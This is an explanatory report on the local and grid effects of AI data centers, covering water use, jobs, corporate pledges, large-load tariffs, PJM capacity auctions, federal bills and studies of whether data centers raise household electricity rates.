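These conditions address one complaint well, because they should keep the county's other water customers from paying for the new pipes. But none of them caps how much water the campus can use. County staff's working assumption, until a tenant chooses a cooling system, was up to 250,000 gallons a day, according to an AI-written summary of the meeting, Citizen Portal's *Board approves rezoning, height waiver for proposed data‑center campus near Page Road* (2025). Gallagher expects the campus to need about as much water as other commercial developments.

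Even a much larger sum doesn't always persuade a board. In May 2026, supervisors in Hanover County, also near Richmond, voted 4–3 against a 430-acre campus that would have paid an estimated $901 million in property tax, according to *Hanover supervisors reject 430-acre data center campus* (Janney, 2026). Residents had objected over water, the environment, traffic and noise. The same month, a joint board of Danville and Pittsylvania County, in southern Virginia, approved an agreement for a campus that could cost $100 billion over 30 years, according to WSLS (2026). New revenue also doesn't automatically lower a homeowner's taxes. The board has to decide to cut the rate, or at least not raise it, rather than spend the money on something else.

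### Construction work

Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers have risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the overall construction trend, up from its June estimate of 212,000. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, cautions that the figure is not a headcount and that the work ends when the building is finished. Still, the work comes at a useful time for the trades. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, while specialty contractors on nonresidential buildings added 8,800 jobs.

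North America's Building Trades Unions, the federation of construction unions, signed an agreement with Microsoft in January 2026 to expand apprenticeships where the company builds. The federation will also help identify qualified contractors to bid on the work. Its members gain from almost any large project, so their support is weak evidence that a particular town will benefit.

Data centers create far fewer permanent jobs than construction jobs. A large data center often employs dozens to a few hundred people, sometimes less than a tenth of the number who built it, according to *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026). Microsoft reports about 1,180 workers at its data centers in three Virginia counties and expects new buildings there to support 5,190 construction jobs. Powhatan's first 120 acres are projected to bring 165 jobs, or one for about every $16 million invested.

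Construction doesn't always end quickly. Microsoft says it has kept thousands of construction workers employed around Quincy for almost two decades because it kept adding buildings. But the company also admits that local people may not get the jobs without training. The Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimates that the country is short of about 439,000 construction workers. That shortage is good for electricians who already live nearby, but it also makes it more likely that a rural county's crews will come from elsewhere and then leave.

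### Competition with China

AI development needs computing power, which needs data centers and electricity. Supporters argue that if the United States adds these slowly, China will gain an economic and military advantage. Microsoft makes a milder argument, that the country will keep its lead in AI only if its power supply grows rapidly. O'Leary made the argument about China in support of Stratos and suggested that the Pentagon could be a customer.

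Paul Morris, the executive director of Utah's Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), said that an assistant undersecretary for the Air Force had asked the agency to help find a data center site in Utah, citing an executive order from President Trump on large data centers and reliable power. Morris called the matter "a national security imperative" in a clip broadcast in On Point's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center*. Leia Larsen, a Salt Lake Tribune reporter, told the program that people in Box Elder County were skeptical, partly because the military is "famously not underfunded".

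Even if accepted in full, the argument is a stronger reason to want many data centers in the country than to want one in Hansel Valley. If Hanover County refuses a campus, the developer may build it in another county, which would delay the computing power by some months. The argument is stronger against a national moratorium, or if so many places refuse that developers run out of sites with enough electricity.

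It also doesn't settle who should pay for the electricity or where the water should come from. Microsoft considers it "unfair and politically unrealistic" to ask the public to cover AI's added electricity costs, however useful AI turns out to be. A resident of Box Elder County could agree that the country needs more computing power and still ask why the Great Salt Lake should supply the water.

### What companies promised in 2026

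By October, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were all promising host communities more money or less secrecy (Huamani, 2026, *'It's impossible to build without them'*). Sam Burleigh, who helped start a residents' group in Montour County, Pennsylvania, called the commitments "propaganda". In November, OpenAI pledged to protect local resources and report on the impact of its data centers (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*). Seven companies had already signed a White House pledge about paying for power (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *"Good-Neighbor" Commitments for Data Centers*).

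Microsoft's promises are the most detailed. It aims to improve "water-use intensity" by 40% by 2030 at the data centers it owns. Intensity measures water use per unit of activity, so total water use would still rise if activity grew by more than about two thirds. Microsoft also promises to replenish more water than it withdraws, in the same water districts. Google plans to replenish more than it consumes, which is a less demanding target (Koley and Townsend, 2026, *Google's water stewardship commitments for local communities*).

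Water replenishment can mean repairing leaks in city pipes, which helps quickly, or restoring wetlands, which may do little for a town's supply in the hottest week of the year. Microsoft mostly offers job training, through its union agreement and local colleges, rather than guaranteeing each town a set number of jobs.

Companies have changed their position most on secrecy. Of 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center, 25 had a nondisclosure agreement, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Microsoft said in *Putting communities first* that it would stop using such agreements with local governments and end existing ones, though it will still try to keep trade secrets and security details out of public records. At an Ohio hearing, Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same commitment,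 Bisnow reported. By October 23, Google and Meta had said they would also allow more scrutiny, as Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business had done before them (Cooter, 2026, *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans*). Microsoft's policy doesn't mention private landowners, and Larsen said at least one rancher near the Stratos site had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

### Which promises a town can enforce

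A town usually can't enforce a corporate pledge in court. Microsoft's pledge also covers only places where it builds, owns and operates data centers, so a town where Microsoft rents space from a developer can't rely on it. Powhatan's supervisors had no tenant whose pledges they could read. The county's protection comes from the zoning conditions, which in Virginia also bind later owners.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) compares ten agreements between developers and local governments. Some of them turn the kinds of promises that companies make in public into terms that a government can enforce:

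| Subject | Public promise | Enforceable version |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Replenish more than the company withdraws or consumes | Lancaster, Pennsylvania: a limit of 20,000 gallons a day |
| Jobs | Create jobs for residents | El Paso, Texas: tax breaks depend on 50 jobs and $800 million of investment |
| Money | Invest in local nonprofits and training | Lancaster: $20 million for two funds, backed by a bank's letter of credit |

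Signed agreements can include terms that aren't binding, however. The agreement in Pima County, Arizona, lists specific sums, but they are projections that the developer pays at its sole discretion. In Marysville, Ohio, the developer agreed only to cooperate on roads in a "commercially reasonable manner". A county can also write limits into its own rules. Caroline County, Virginia, prohibited the use of drinking water for industrial cooling, according to the Governor of Virginia.

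Even a firm limit on water use requires a meter that someone outside the company can read. Water utilities and environmental advocates told the Federation of American Scientists that their most persistent frustration was having no standard reports for each data center that would let them compare its actual water use with what the developer had promised. Microsoft has promised to publish its water use by region, but a town in a region with several Microsoft data centers still couldn't tell how much water the local one uses.

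## The case for building only if data centers pay their own costs

Many governors, state regulators and consumer advocates would accept data centers if the companies paid every cost they cause. In January 2026 the White House and the governors of the 13 states served by the grid operator PJM, who come from both parties, agreed on principles for the grid. EPA (2026) describes the agreement as requiring data centers to pay for power plants built for them, whether they use them or not. Governor Cox of Utah has said his state welcomes innovation, "but not at the expense of hardworking families", and Microsoft takes a similar position.

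With so many people agreeing on the principle, the real disputes are about which costs count and who can make a company pay them.

### How other customers end up paying

The simplest cost shift happens when a large customer doesn't turn up as planned. In a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers, a utility whose only other customers are a million households spends $400 million on a substation and high-voltage lines for a 500-megawatt data center. Repaying that money with a return for investors, and maintaining the equipment, costs $50 million a year for 40 years. The utility plans to collect this by charging the data center $100,000 a year for each megawatt it draws.

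- If the data center opens two years late, $100 million goes unpaid, or $100 per household.
- If it opens on time but draws only 250 megawatts, the shortfall is $25 million a year, or $25 per household.
- If it leaves after 12 years, the whole $50 million a year goes unpaid for the remaining 28 years, unless another customer takes over the connection.

Regulators generally let a utility recover any prudent spending, so households, not the utility's shareholders, would probably pay the shortfall.

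Costs can also shift to other customers when a data center uses all the power it ordered. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review partly funded by Google's charitable arm, describes two ways this happens. A data center may pay for its own substation while the utility classifies the bigger lines behind it as a reliability upgrade and charges everyone for them. Or the utility may attract the data center with a confidential contract priced below the cost of serving it. The review cites an estimate that utilities charged customers in seven PJM states $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centers. That estimate appears to come from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and it covers all customers, so data centers paid some of it themselves.

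### Large-load tariffs in Ohio and Virginia

A large-load tariff requires the customer to commit to paying before the utility builds. Two of the best-known are those of AEP Ohio, which serves the fast-growing data center market around Columbus, and Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia.

| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion, Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | July 2025 | November 2025, effective January 1, 2027 |
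| Who it covers | New data centers, and expansions, above 25 MW | Customers of 25 MW or more with steady demand |
| Minimum payment for wires | Up to 85% of contracted capacity | 85% of contracted demand |
| Minimum payment for generation | None | 60% of contracted demand |
| Contract length | Up to 12 years, including a ramp-up of up to 4 | 14 years |
| Leaving early | Possible after 5 years plus the ramp-up, for 36 months of minimum charges | Termination fee |

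The Ohio terms come from the law firm Vorys, the utility's parent company AEP, and Power Magazine. The Virginia terms come from WYDaily (2025), the conservation group Piedmont Environmental Council, and Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers*.

Ohio's terms would help the hypothetical households a lot if the data center drew only half its planned power, because it would still owe 85% of the planned charge, or $42.5 million a year. That cuts the shortfall from $25 to $7.50 per household. The terms would help much less if the data center left. After nine years (a four-year ramp-up plus five more years), the exit fee would be $127.5 million, enough to cover the equipment for about two and a half of its 31 remaining years. If the data center left when its contract ended after 12 years, it would owe nothing more. Another customer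 might want the connection, but probably not if the first one left because demand for AI had fallen everywhere.

A contract is also worth little if the company that signed it goes bankrupt. AEP Ohio therefore requires proof of finances, and more collateral from companies without high credit ratings and plenty of cash. A utility will build too much if it builds for every speculative developer, because they sometimes request power before they have a tenant. These requirements should discourage them.

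Generation costs are harder to cover. Suppose Dominion's 60% minimum applied to the same 500-megawatt data center, and the power plants serving it cost $300 million a year. If the data center used half the power it had planned to, it would pay $180 million, leaving $120 million uncovered. The utility could reduce that loss by selling some of the unused power.

Virginia's regulator also put off deciding how to divide the cost of the generation system among households, businesses and data centers, and told Dominion to present a plan in its 2027 rate case. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) treats this delay as the order's main failure, while the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025) welcomes "much stronger financial requirements" for the largest customers. Both have a point,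 because the minimum payments protect households from data centers that use too little power but don't settle how much of the ordinary cost each group should pay.

The technology companies contested these terms. Ohio's commission had to choose between two rival settlements, according to PUCO (2025). Microsoft, Google, Amazon and an industry coalition backed one. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, backed the other, which the commission chose. The Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) says the companies' version "would have shifted more costs onto residential consumers' electric bills", though the Counsel isn't neutral, since it was a party to the winning settlement. The dispute shows that a company can support paying its own costs and still disagree about what that requires.

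### Why a tariff doesn't stop the market price from rising

A tariff can recover the cost of wires from the customer who needed them, but it doesn't stop new demand from raising the price everyone pays for generation.

Imagine a grid where existing customers need 100,000 megawatts of capacity and the auction price is $100 per megawatt per day. They pay $10 million a day. Data centers then add 5,000 megawatts, plants are scarce, and the price rises to $150. The data centers pay $750,000 a day for their own capacity, at the same price as everyone else. The existing customers now pay $15 million, which is $5 million more for exactly what they had before. (These figures are also illustrative.)

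Everyone in this example has followed the tariff and paid their bills. The extra $5 million goes to power plant owners, including those with old plants whose costs haven't changed. New plants may eventually bring the price back down, but connecting them to the grid takes five years on average, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

A state commission can't protect households from these costs alone. Even with a perfect tariff, Ohio households would pay more if data centers in Virginia pushed up the capacity auction price. This is the biggest weakness in the position, at least inside PJM, where the market monitor attributes 46% of the charges from the last four main capacity auctions to data centers.

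### Bringing their own power

Data centers could add as much electricity supply as they use. One that runs entirely on its own new plants, with no grid connection, doesn't raise the auction price or need shared lines. But it may still affect bills if it burns a lot of natural gas, because it competes with utilities for the fuel that produces 43% of US electricity and often sets the wholesale price.

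On-site generation also protects other customers less if the data center keeps a grid connection for backup, because the utility may have to keep plants and lines ready in case the data center's generators fail. The on-site plant also has to be new, because if a data center takes over the output of an existing plant, everyone else has to replace that power. FERC, the federal regulator, has ordered PJM to write rules for data centers located at power plants, under which a plant can't leave the grid to serve a data center unless the plant's owner or the technology company pays for the resulting transmission upgrades.

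Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, wants data centers to contract for their own generation first. He proposes that PJM hold separate auctions for those that can't, and buy capacity for them under 15-year contracts. He told Utility Dive that "there's only one way" to do what the companies say is right, "and that is to run a separate auction".

In the example above, a separate auction would return the ordinary one to 100,000 megawatts and a price of $100. If new plants cost $400 per megawatt per day, the data centers would pay $2 million a day instead of $750,000, and other customers would save $5 million a day. A separate auction would also remove uncertain forecasts from the ordinary one, so households would not buy capacity years in advance for a project that never opened. But the separate auction would cover only capacity. Bowring says data centers have also raised energy and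 transmission costs, and those would need other remedies.

PJM has adopted parts of this idea. Its "backstop" plan is a one-time purchase of new capacity, under contracts of up to 15 years, to fill a shortfall of about 6,800 megawatts left by its last auction. PJM would pay up to an average of $555 per megawatt per day, above the $325 cap on the ordinary auction, and would divide the cost according to where large customers are growing. According to PJM (2026), FERC largely accepted the plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months to settle certain issues. PJM filed an amended version in October and hopes to start buying on March 1, 2027.

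This falls short of Bowring's proposal in two ways. Data centers' demand had already counted in the ordinary auction and affected the price. PJM would also bill the utilities and other companies that supply power to customers, leaving states to make sure those companies charged data centers rather than households. Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, reported PJM's view that the plan's success depends on states doing this.

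The purchase may also be small. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). That is good news for the grid, but it supports Bowring's complaint about forecasts, because the ordinary auction had already set its price using the higher ones.

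Another PJM plan came closer to solving the price problem. From June 2027, it would have required new customers of 50 megawatts or more that hadn't brought their own capacity to cut their power use when the grid was under stress, such as in a heat wave. PJM would have stopped buying capacity for them in the ordinary auction, so they would no longer have raised its price. Chilsen (2026), writing for the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, called this a "big win for consumers" in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM therefore depends on the states to protect households.

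### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists five commitments:

1. Build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and pay its full cost.
2. Pay for all the new power lines and other delivery upgrades their data centers require.
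3. Negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power.
4. Invest in local jobs and training.
5. Work with grid operators and, when possible, make backup generators available during shortages.

The first commitment goes further than most tariffs because new supply keeps the market price down. But it has no deadline for when that supply must be ready. A company could open a data center in 2027, buy power from a plant that opens in 2031, and reasonably say it had met the commitment, while other customers paid higher prices for four years.

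The pledge sets no penalty for companies that break it. President Trump's proclamation the same day declares the pledge national policy and says the companies "guarantee" that data centers won't raise household electricity costs, but it creates no reporting duty, inspector or fine (White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026)). Rivera Rivota and colleagues note that the pledge relies on later negotiations among companies, utilities and state regulators. CEPR, a left-leaning think tank, called it a "pinky swear". Bowring says that even companies that intend to keep the promise can't do so under PJM's current rules, because their demand goes into the same auction as everyone else's.

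The administration has tried to answer these doubts by extending the pledge on July 23 to governors, utilities and developers. The White House now lists more than 300 organizations as signatories, including Dominion and AEP Ohio. Its argument that everyone who sets, pays or charges power prices has now made a commitment is an overstatement. The 23 governors promised to apply the principles only "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions", and only four of them lead states in PJM, which is not on the list itself.

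The pledge can still be useful as an argument. According to Chilsen, when PJM proposed paying data centers to cut their power use, it pointed out that companies that had signed the pledge were obliged to refuse the money. A state commission could likewise ask a company that signed why it was opposing a minimum payment. The pledge becomes enforceable once it is written into a tariff or a signed contract.

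### The bills in Congress

The Ratepayer Protection Act would set a federal standard requiring electricity customers of 100 megawatts or more to pay the full cost of the generation and grid upgrades they need. States would have to consider the standard but could decline to adopt it. The bill's House sponsors are Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. A House committee approved it 52–0 on July 21 (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026)), and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio introduced a Senate version the same month.

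The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act on September 16. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected it to "largely reinforce" what states were already doing (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Senate Democrats blocked it later that month and dismissed it as political messaging, according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026).

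In February, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a stricter bill, the GRID Act. It would bar data centers above 20 megawatts from connecting to the grid unless they could show that they wouldn't raise prices for other customers. This deals directly with the market price, but it would be hard to administer. One data center's effect on an auction depends on what every other buyer and power plant does, so honest experts could easily disagree about whether it qualified to connect.

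### Objections from opponents and developers

Opponents of data centers doubt that utilities and regulators will make the companies pay their own costs. A utility earns a return on what it builds, so it has a reason to build for data centers even if the demand forecasts are doubtful. It may also keep any savings that data centers bring. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) argues that some utilities calculate rates from new, higher costs and old, lower sales, which locks in higher rates even as data centers buy more power. Regulators can require up-to-date sales figures and adjust rates more often, but someone has to notice the problem in a long, technical rate case.

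They also object that the contracts are too short. Power plants and lines can last 40 or 50 years, but the contracts last only 12 or 14. The Piedmont Environmental Council asked Virginia for 20-year contracts. Longer contracts would protect households better, but few companies can predict their computing needs that far ahead. Other customers may also eventually use the same lines, so it isn't obvious that the first data center should pay for the lines for as long as they last.

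Developers complain that regulators are singling them out, even though a steel mill can also close early. Ohio's commission answered that data centers carry "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" (quoted by EPRI). If demand for AI falls, many data centers could cut back at the same time, whereas a mill and a hospital probably wouldn't do so together. The complaint has more legal force in the wholesale market, as FERC's October decision shows.

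Some developers could also argue that they already pay more than their share. A review by Rivera Rivota and colleagues cites a study of four states in which large data centers either had no effect on other customers' rates or paid more than they cost to serve. The surplus was about $3.4 million in 2025 for a typical 100-megawatt site. According to the review, though, other customers benefit only if regulators make data centers pay up front for their own grid upgrades. A developer confident of using the power also has little to fear from a minimum payment, because it would owe about the same amount anyway.

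Delay is a more serious problem for data center companies, because a finished data center could sit idle for years while it waits for a new power plant. A company could connect sooner by agreeing to use batteries or reduce its demand during the few hours when the grid is short of power. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that a data center that does this and also supplies its own power capacity could reach full operation three to five years faster than through the usual process. The company would have to accept some interruptions, or pay for enough batteries and generators to avoid them.

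States can also make developers wait until the rules are ready. Delaware paused new connections above 25 megawatts while it wrote its tariff, so that no large data center could connect on the old terms.

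## Whether data centers have raised household bills so far

Regulators and companies wrote most of the tariffs and pledges of 2025 and 2026 to protect households from future costs, but many residents say data centers have already raised their bills. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has denied that any data center has made anyone's power more expensive, according to E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don't do — to electricity prices*.

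Several groups of economists have studied the rates customers actually paid. One group found that data centers lowered household rates by several percent. Others found increases, from less than 1% to about 4%. Even the largest of these increases is small compared with the total rise in rates since 2019.

### How much prices have risen, and why

Residential electricity rates rose 33% between 2019 and 2025, but most of that was general inflation. After adjusting for inflation, the average rate across all customers in 2025 was only 3% higher than in 2019, and 6% lower than in 2010. These figures are from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026). Utility Dive reported on the July update.

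Suppose a household paid $113 a month in 2019 and $150 in 2025 for the same amount of electricity. Inflation accounts for roughly three quarters of the $37 increase, and other causes account for the remaining $8 or $9.

Average rates roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose 2.6% in real terms in 2025. Residential rates rose more than twice as fast as inflation that year, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. People also compare this year's bill with last year's, not with an inflation-adjusted average, and some have little room in their budgets for even a small increase. A third of households earning less than $50,000 a year spend at least 5% of their income on electricity.

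Changes in electricity prices varied widely between states. Real prices fell in 23 states between 2019 and 2025 and rose in the other 27. They rose by more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in California, more than 4 cents in Maine, and more than 2 cents in New York, New Jersey, Maryland and three New England states.

Some causes of higher bills clearly have little to do with data centers. Wildfire costs make up about 17% of what California's utilities need to collect, which adds roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Repairs after the 2024 hurricanes added 1.2 to 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in Florida. In Maine, the average Central Maine Power household is paying about $20 a month for the winter storms of 2024. Natural gas prices also affect rates wherever gas plants set the wholesale price of electricity, and rates tend to rise quickly when gas gets more expensive and fall slowly when it gets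 cheaper.

Utilities are also replacing old equipment. About 70% of the country's transmission lines and power transformers are at least 25 years old, and copper costs about 50% more than in 2016. Annual investment in local poles and wires rose 160% between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion. More rate increases are probably coming, because investor-owned utilities requested a record $18.2 billion in 2025, and regulators have recently approved about 64% of what utilities requested.

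Customers in California, New York and New England also bought less electricity from their utilities, and rooftop solar grew a lot in all three. The utilities had to spread the cost of the same poles and wires over fewer kilowatt-hours, which pushed rates up further.

### EPRI's finding that data centers lowered rates

If falling sales raise rates, growing sales should be able to lower them, as long as the new demand costs less to serve than the current average. Watten and colleagues at EPRI argue that it usually does.

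On a grid with spare capacity, the extra cost of supplying more electricity is mostly fuel, estimated at about half the average price. Suppose a utility sells 100 kilowatt-hours at 12 cents each and collects $12. If supplying 10 more costs 6 cents each, it needs to collect $12.60 for 110 kilowatt-hours, or about 11.5 cents each.

The saving shrinks once the utility has to build new power plants. A new gas plant has typically had fixed costs of about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. That figure is now closer to 4 cents, because the recent shortage of gas turbines has raised construction costs by about 60% and the utility also has to build some reserve capacity. Even with fuel included, the total is still below average retail rates nearly everywhere, by their calculation.

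That calculation fits a utility that owns its plants better than it fits a market like PJM. Where utilities buy power at market prices, a shortage also raises what they pay existing plants. Watten and colleagues acknowledge this extra cost, but their basic formula leaves it out.

The theory is hard to check against actual prices because developers look for places where they expect power to stay cheap. If they choose well, rates in those places will rise slowly even if data centers push them up a little. Virginia added the most data centers and had roughly average price increases, while California had the largest increases and added few data centers relative to its size. That pattern looks like evidence that data centers don't raise rates, but it could also reflect where developers chose to build.

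The bias could also run the other way. Data centers might cluster where utilities connect new customers quickly, and those utilities may have rising rates because they spend more on their grids.

To get around this problem, the researchers needed a factor that influenced which states companies built in but was unrelated to expected power prices. They chose the length of highway that the 1947 interstate plan gave each state. Data centers need fiber-optic cable, and telecom companies later laid much of the country's fiber along those highways. The 1947 planners did not choose routes based on what electricity would cost in 2020.

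Economists call this an instrumental variable. The method has two steps:

1. Predict how much data center capacity each state would have from its planned highway length, while accounting for its population, economic output and household electricity sales.
2. Check whether household rates were lower in states with more predicted capacity than in other states in the same region.

Using data from the contiguous United States for 2015 to 2024, Watten and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%. They calculate that growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average household's rate by about 6%, or nearly $10 a month on a $150 bill.

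### How far to trust the 6%

The 6% figure is probably too high, judging by the researchers' own evidence. They applied an estimate from all ten years of data to growth in the last six. When they used only data from 2019 to 2024, the effect was half as large, which implies a reduction of about 3%.

The highway plan is also a weak predictor of where data centers went. Its F statistic, a measure of the predictor's strength, is 7.8 in the main estimate, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be above 10. In the estimate for 2019 to 2024 it is 21.6, which is another reason to prefer the smaller effect. A weak predictor, or instrument, can give badly misleading results, so the researchers also ran a test designed for weak instruments. For what they call a doubling of capacity, it gives a reduction of between 1.4% and 12.1%, around a central estimate of 3.5%. The size of the effect is therefore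 very uncertain, but the weakness of the instrument alone doesn't account for the reduction.

The paper also describes growth imprecisely by treating differences on a logarithmic scale as percentages, which works for small changes but not large ones. In its main estimate, a true doubling would lower rates by about 2.4%. The growth it describes as 160% is closer to a fivefold increase.

A more serious worry is that highways might be linked to electricity rates in some other way. A state with long interstates may also have more open land for cheap power plants, or more factories with steady power use. The researchers account for population and economic output, and their result hardly changed when they also accounted for new wind, solar, gas and battery capacity. But no statistical test can prove that they have accounted for every such difference.

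The 1947 plan never changes, so it also can't be used to compare a state with its own past. The study has to compare states within 16 regions instead. California, Florida, New York and Texas are each their own region, so this comparison provides very little information about four of the largest states.

When they left out the highways and compared each state with itself over time, the effect fell to about a tenth of the main estimate. When they compared changes from one year to the next, it was zero. They suggest that the savings take time to reach customers, which is plausible because utilities don't reset their rates every year. But the data would also look like this if data centers had little effect either way.

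Comparisons of state averages can miss costs that cross state borders. PJM's capacity auction can charge customers in New Jersey for demand in Virginia, and if data centers raised bills equally in both states, a comparison between them would show no effect. Watten and colleagues tested whether data centers raised rates in neighboring states, but the highway plan predicted almost nothing in that test (F statistic of 0.6), and the plausible range for the result was unlimited in both directions. Their summary for general readers says truthfully that they "find no evidence" of cross-border impacts, but a test that weak was unlikely to detect any.

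The data also stop just before the period that worries people most. Bills in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Maryland rose significantly in mid-2025, after a jump in PJM's capacity price. Prices also rose in 2025 in Virginia and Texas, where they had been falling in real terms. The researchers warn that their findings come from a period of fairly modest construction and may not hold for much larger AI campuses.

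Utilities fund EPRI and profit from building for new customers, which is a reason to check the study carefully, though the researchers published the weaker results alongside the headline one. The study is decent evidence that data centers did not greatly raise rates in the average state before 2025, but much weaker evidence that they lowered rates by 6%.

### Small utilities and small territories

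State averages can also hide local increases in bills. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California looked at individual utilities from 2015 to 2025. They found that when a utility's data center capacity doubled, its residential rates were about 0.62% higher, or less than $1 a month for a typical household.

The increase appeared mainly at rural cooperatives and city-owned utilities. Investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of customers, showed no statistically significant effect. These results come from *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief Hiatt co-wrote for the National Center for Energy Analytics, an advocacy institute that blames wind and solar power for much of the rise in rates. The brief's subtitle, "Don't Blame the Data Centers", is a fair description of the average but less so for customers of small cooperatives.

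Ryu and Hiatt also studied wholesale prices from 2020 to 2025, and the effects there were easier to see:

- In California, they compared individual points on the grid. When a data center opened near one, the charge for crowded power lines rose by $1.45 to $2.30 per megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours).
- In 55 larger price zones across about 30 states, the total wholesale price rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour in the year after a data center opened. The part of the price that covers generating the electricity rose by $5.43.

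The two figures for the larger zones aren't fully consistent. If generation rose by $5.43 and the total by $3.44, the charges for crowded lines and lost power should have fallen by about $2, but the brief describes those as close to zero. The estimates may come from slightly different data, so their direction is more reliable than the exact amounts.

An increase of $3.44 per megawatt-hour would add about $3 to the bill of a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, if its utility bought all its power at that price and passed on the whole increase. Most households pay less than that because many utilities own power plants or buy power in advance at a fixed price. NCEA suggests that cooperatives and city-owned utilities are more exposed because they are smaller and hedge less.

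The brief describes three limits of the study. The retail result is an association, so it could be too high if data centers went to fast-growing areas where rates were rising anyway. Many of the places already had data centers before the study began, so the study is less informative about a town getting its first one. The grid also had adequate reserves for most of the period, and price effects could grow as those reserves shrink.

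An effect of 0.62% per doubling could also add up for a cooperative whose data center capacity doubles several times. Growth from 10 megawatts to 320, for example, is five doublings, which would imply an increase of about 3%, though the pattern may not hold for jumps that large.

Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech estimated a larger effect by comparing electricity prices before and after a county's first data center opened with prices in similar counties that had none. In *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (2026), they write that retail prices rose by about 5% in counties where they could isolate the effect. Their working paper puts the increases at 3.6% for households, 3.6% for shops and offices, and 6.6% for industry. The household increase would add about $5 to a $150 monthly bill.

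Many utilities charge the same rates across a dozen or more counties, so a data center in one county can raise rates in the others, and those without data centers no longer provide a clean comparison. Yue and Zeng got a clear result only where a utility served few neighboring counties. Elsewhere the estimates were weaker or not statistically significant, which they attribute to the difficulty of measuring the effect. They may be right, but larger utilities may instead have absorbed the new demand without raising rates.

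The 5% increase in rates is a little surprising, because the median first data center in Yue and Zeng's study was only 10 megawatts. If it used half of that on average, it would use about as much electricity as 4,000 homes. For that to raise everyone's rates by 5%, the utility would have to be very small or need expensive new equipment. Alternatively, companies may have chosen counties that were already growing, where the utility would have had to spend more anyway. Yue and Zeng say they can't fully rule this out, and that their electricity result is less certain than their results on jobs and wages.

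### Why the studies disagree

The three studies measured different things, so their results contradict each other less than they seem to.

| | EPRI | USC | Georgia Tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | States | Utilities | Counties, mainly those whose utility serves few others |
| Period for retail rates | 2015–2024 | 2015–2025 | 2010–2024 |
| Method | Uses the 1947 highway plan to predict where data centers went | Looks for an association between a utility's data center capacity and its rates | Compares prices before and after the first data center with prices in similar counties |
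| Change measured | 10% more capacity | Twice the capacity | A first data center opens |
| Household rates | About 0.4% lower | 0.62% higher, mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities | 3.6% higher |

All three could be roughly right. Large utilities might spread their fixed costs over more sales while a few small ones face higher costs. Since the large utilities serve most customers, the state average would fall even though some towns paid more.

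A fourth study makes that explanation less certain. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) studied counties from 1995 to 2020, and its main result is that data centers raised electricity prices, the opposite of what EPRI found. Like the EPRI study, it used fiber-optic cable to account for the fact that developers choose where to build. One of its two instruments combines a county's distance from a major fiber hub with the growth of China's data center industry, which is unrelated to any one county's electricity rates.

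However, the increase almost disappeared and was no longer statistically significant when Alvarez and colleagues compared only counties within the same state. EPRI's reduction also shrank to almost nothing when its researchers compared each state only with itself. In both studies, most of the effect comes from comparing different states, which differ in many ways that affect electricity rates. But comparing counties within a state can miss an increase if a utility spreads the cost of a data center across most of the state, because counties with and without data centers then pay the same increase.

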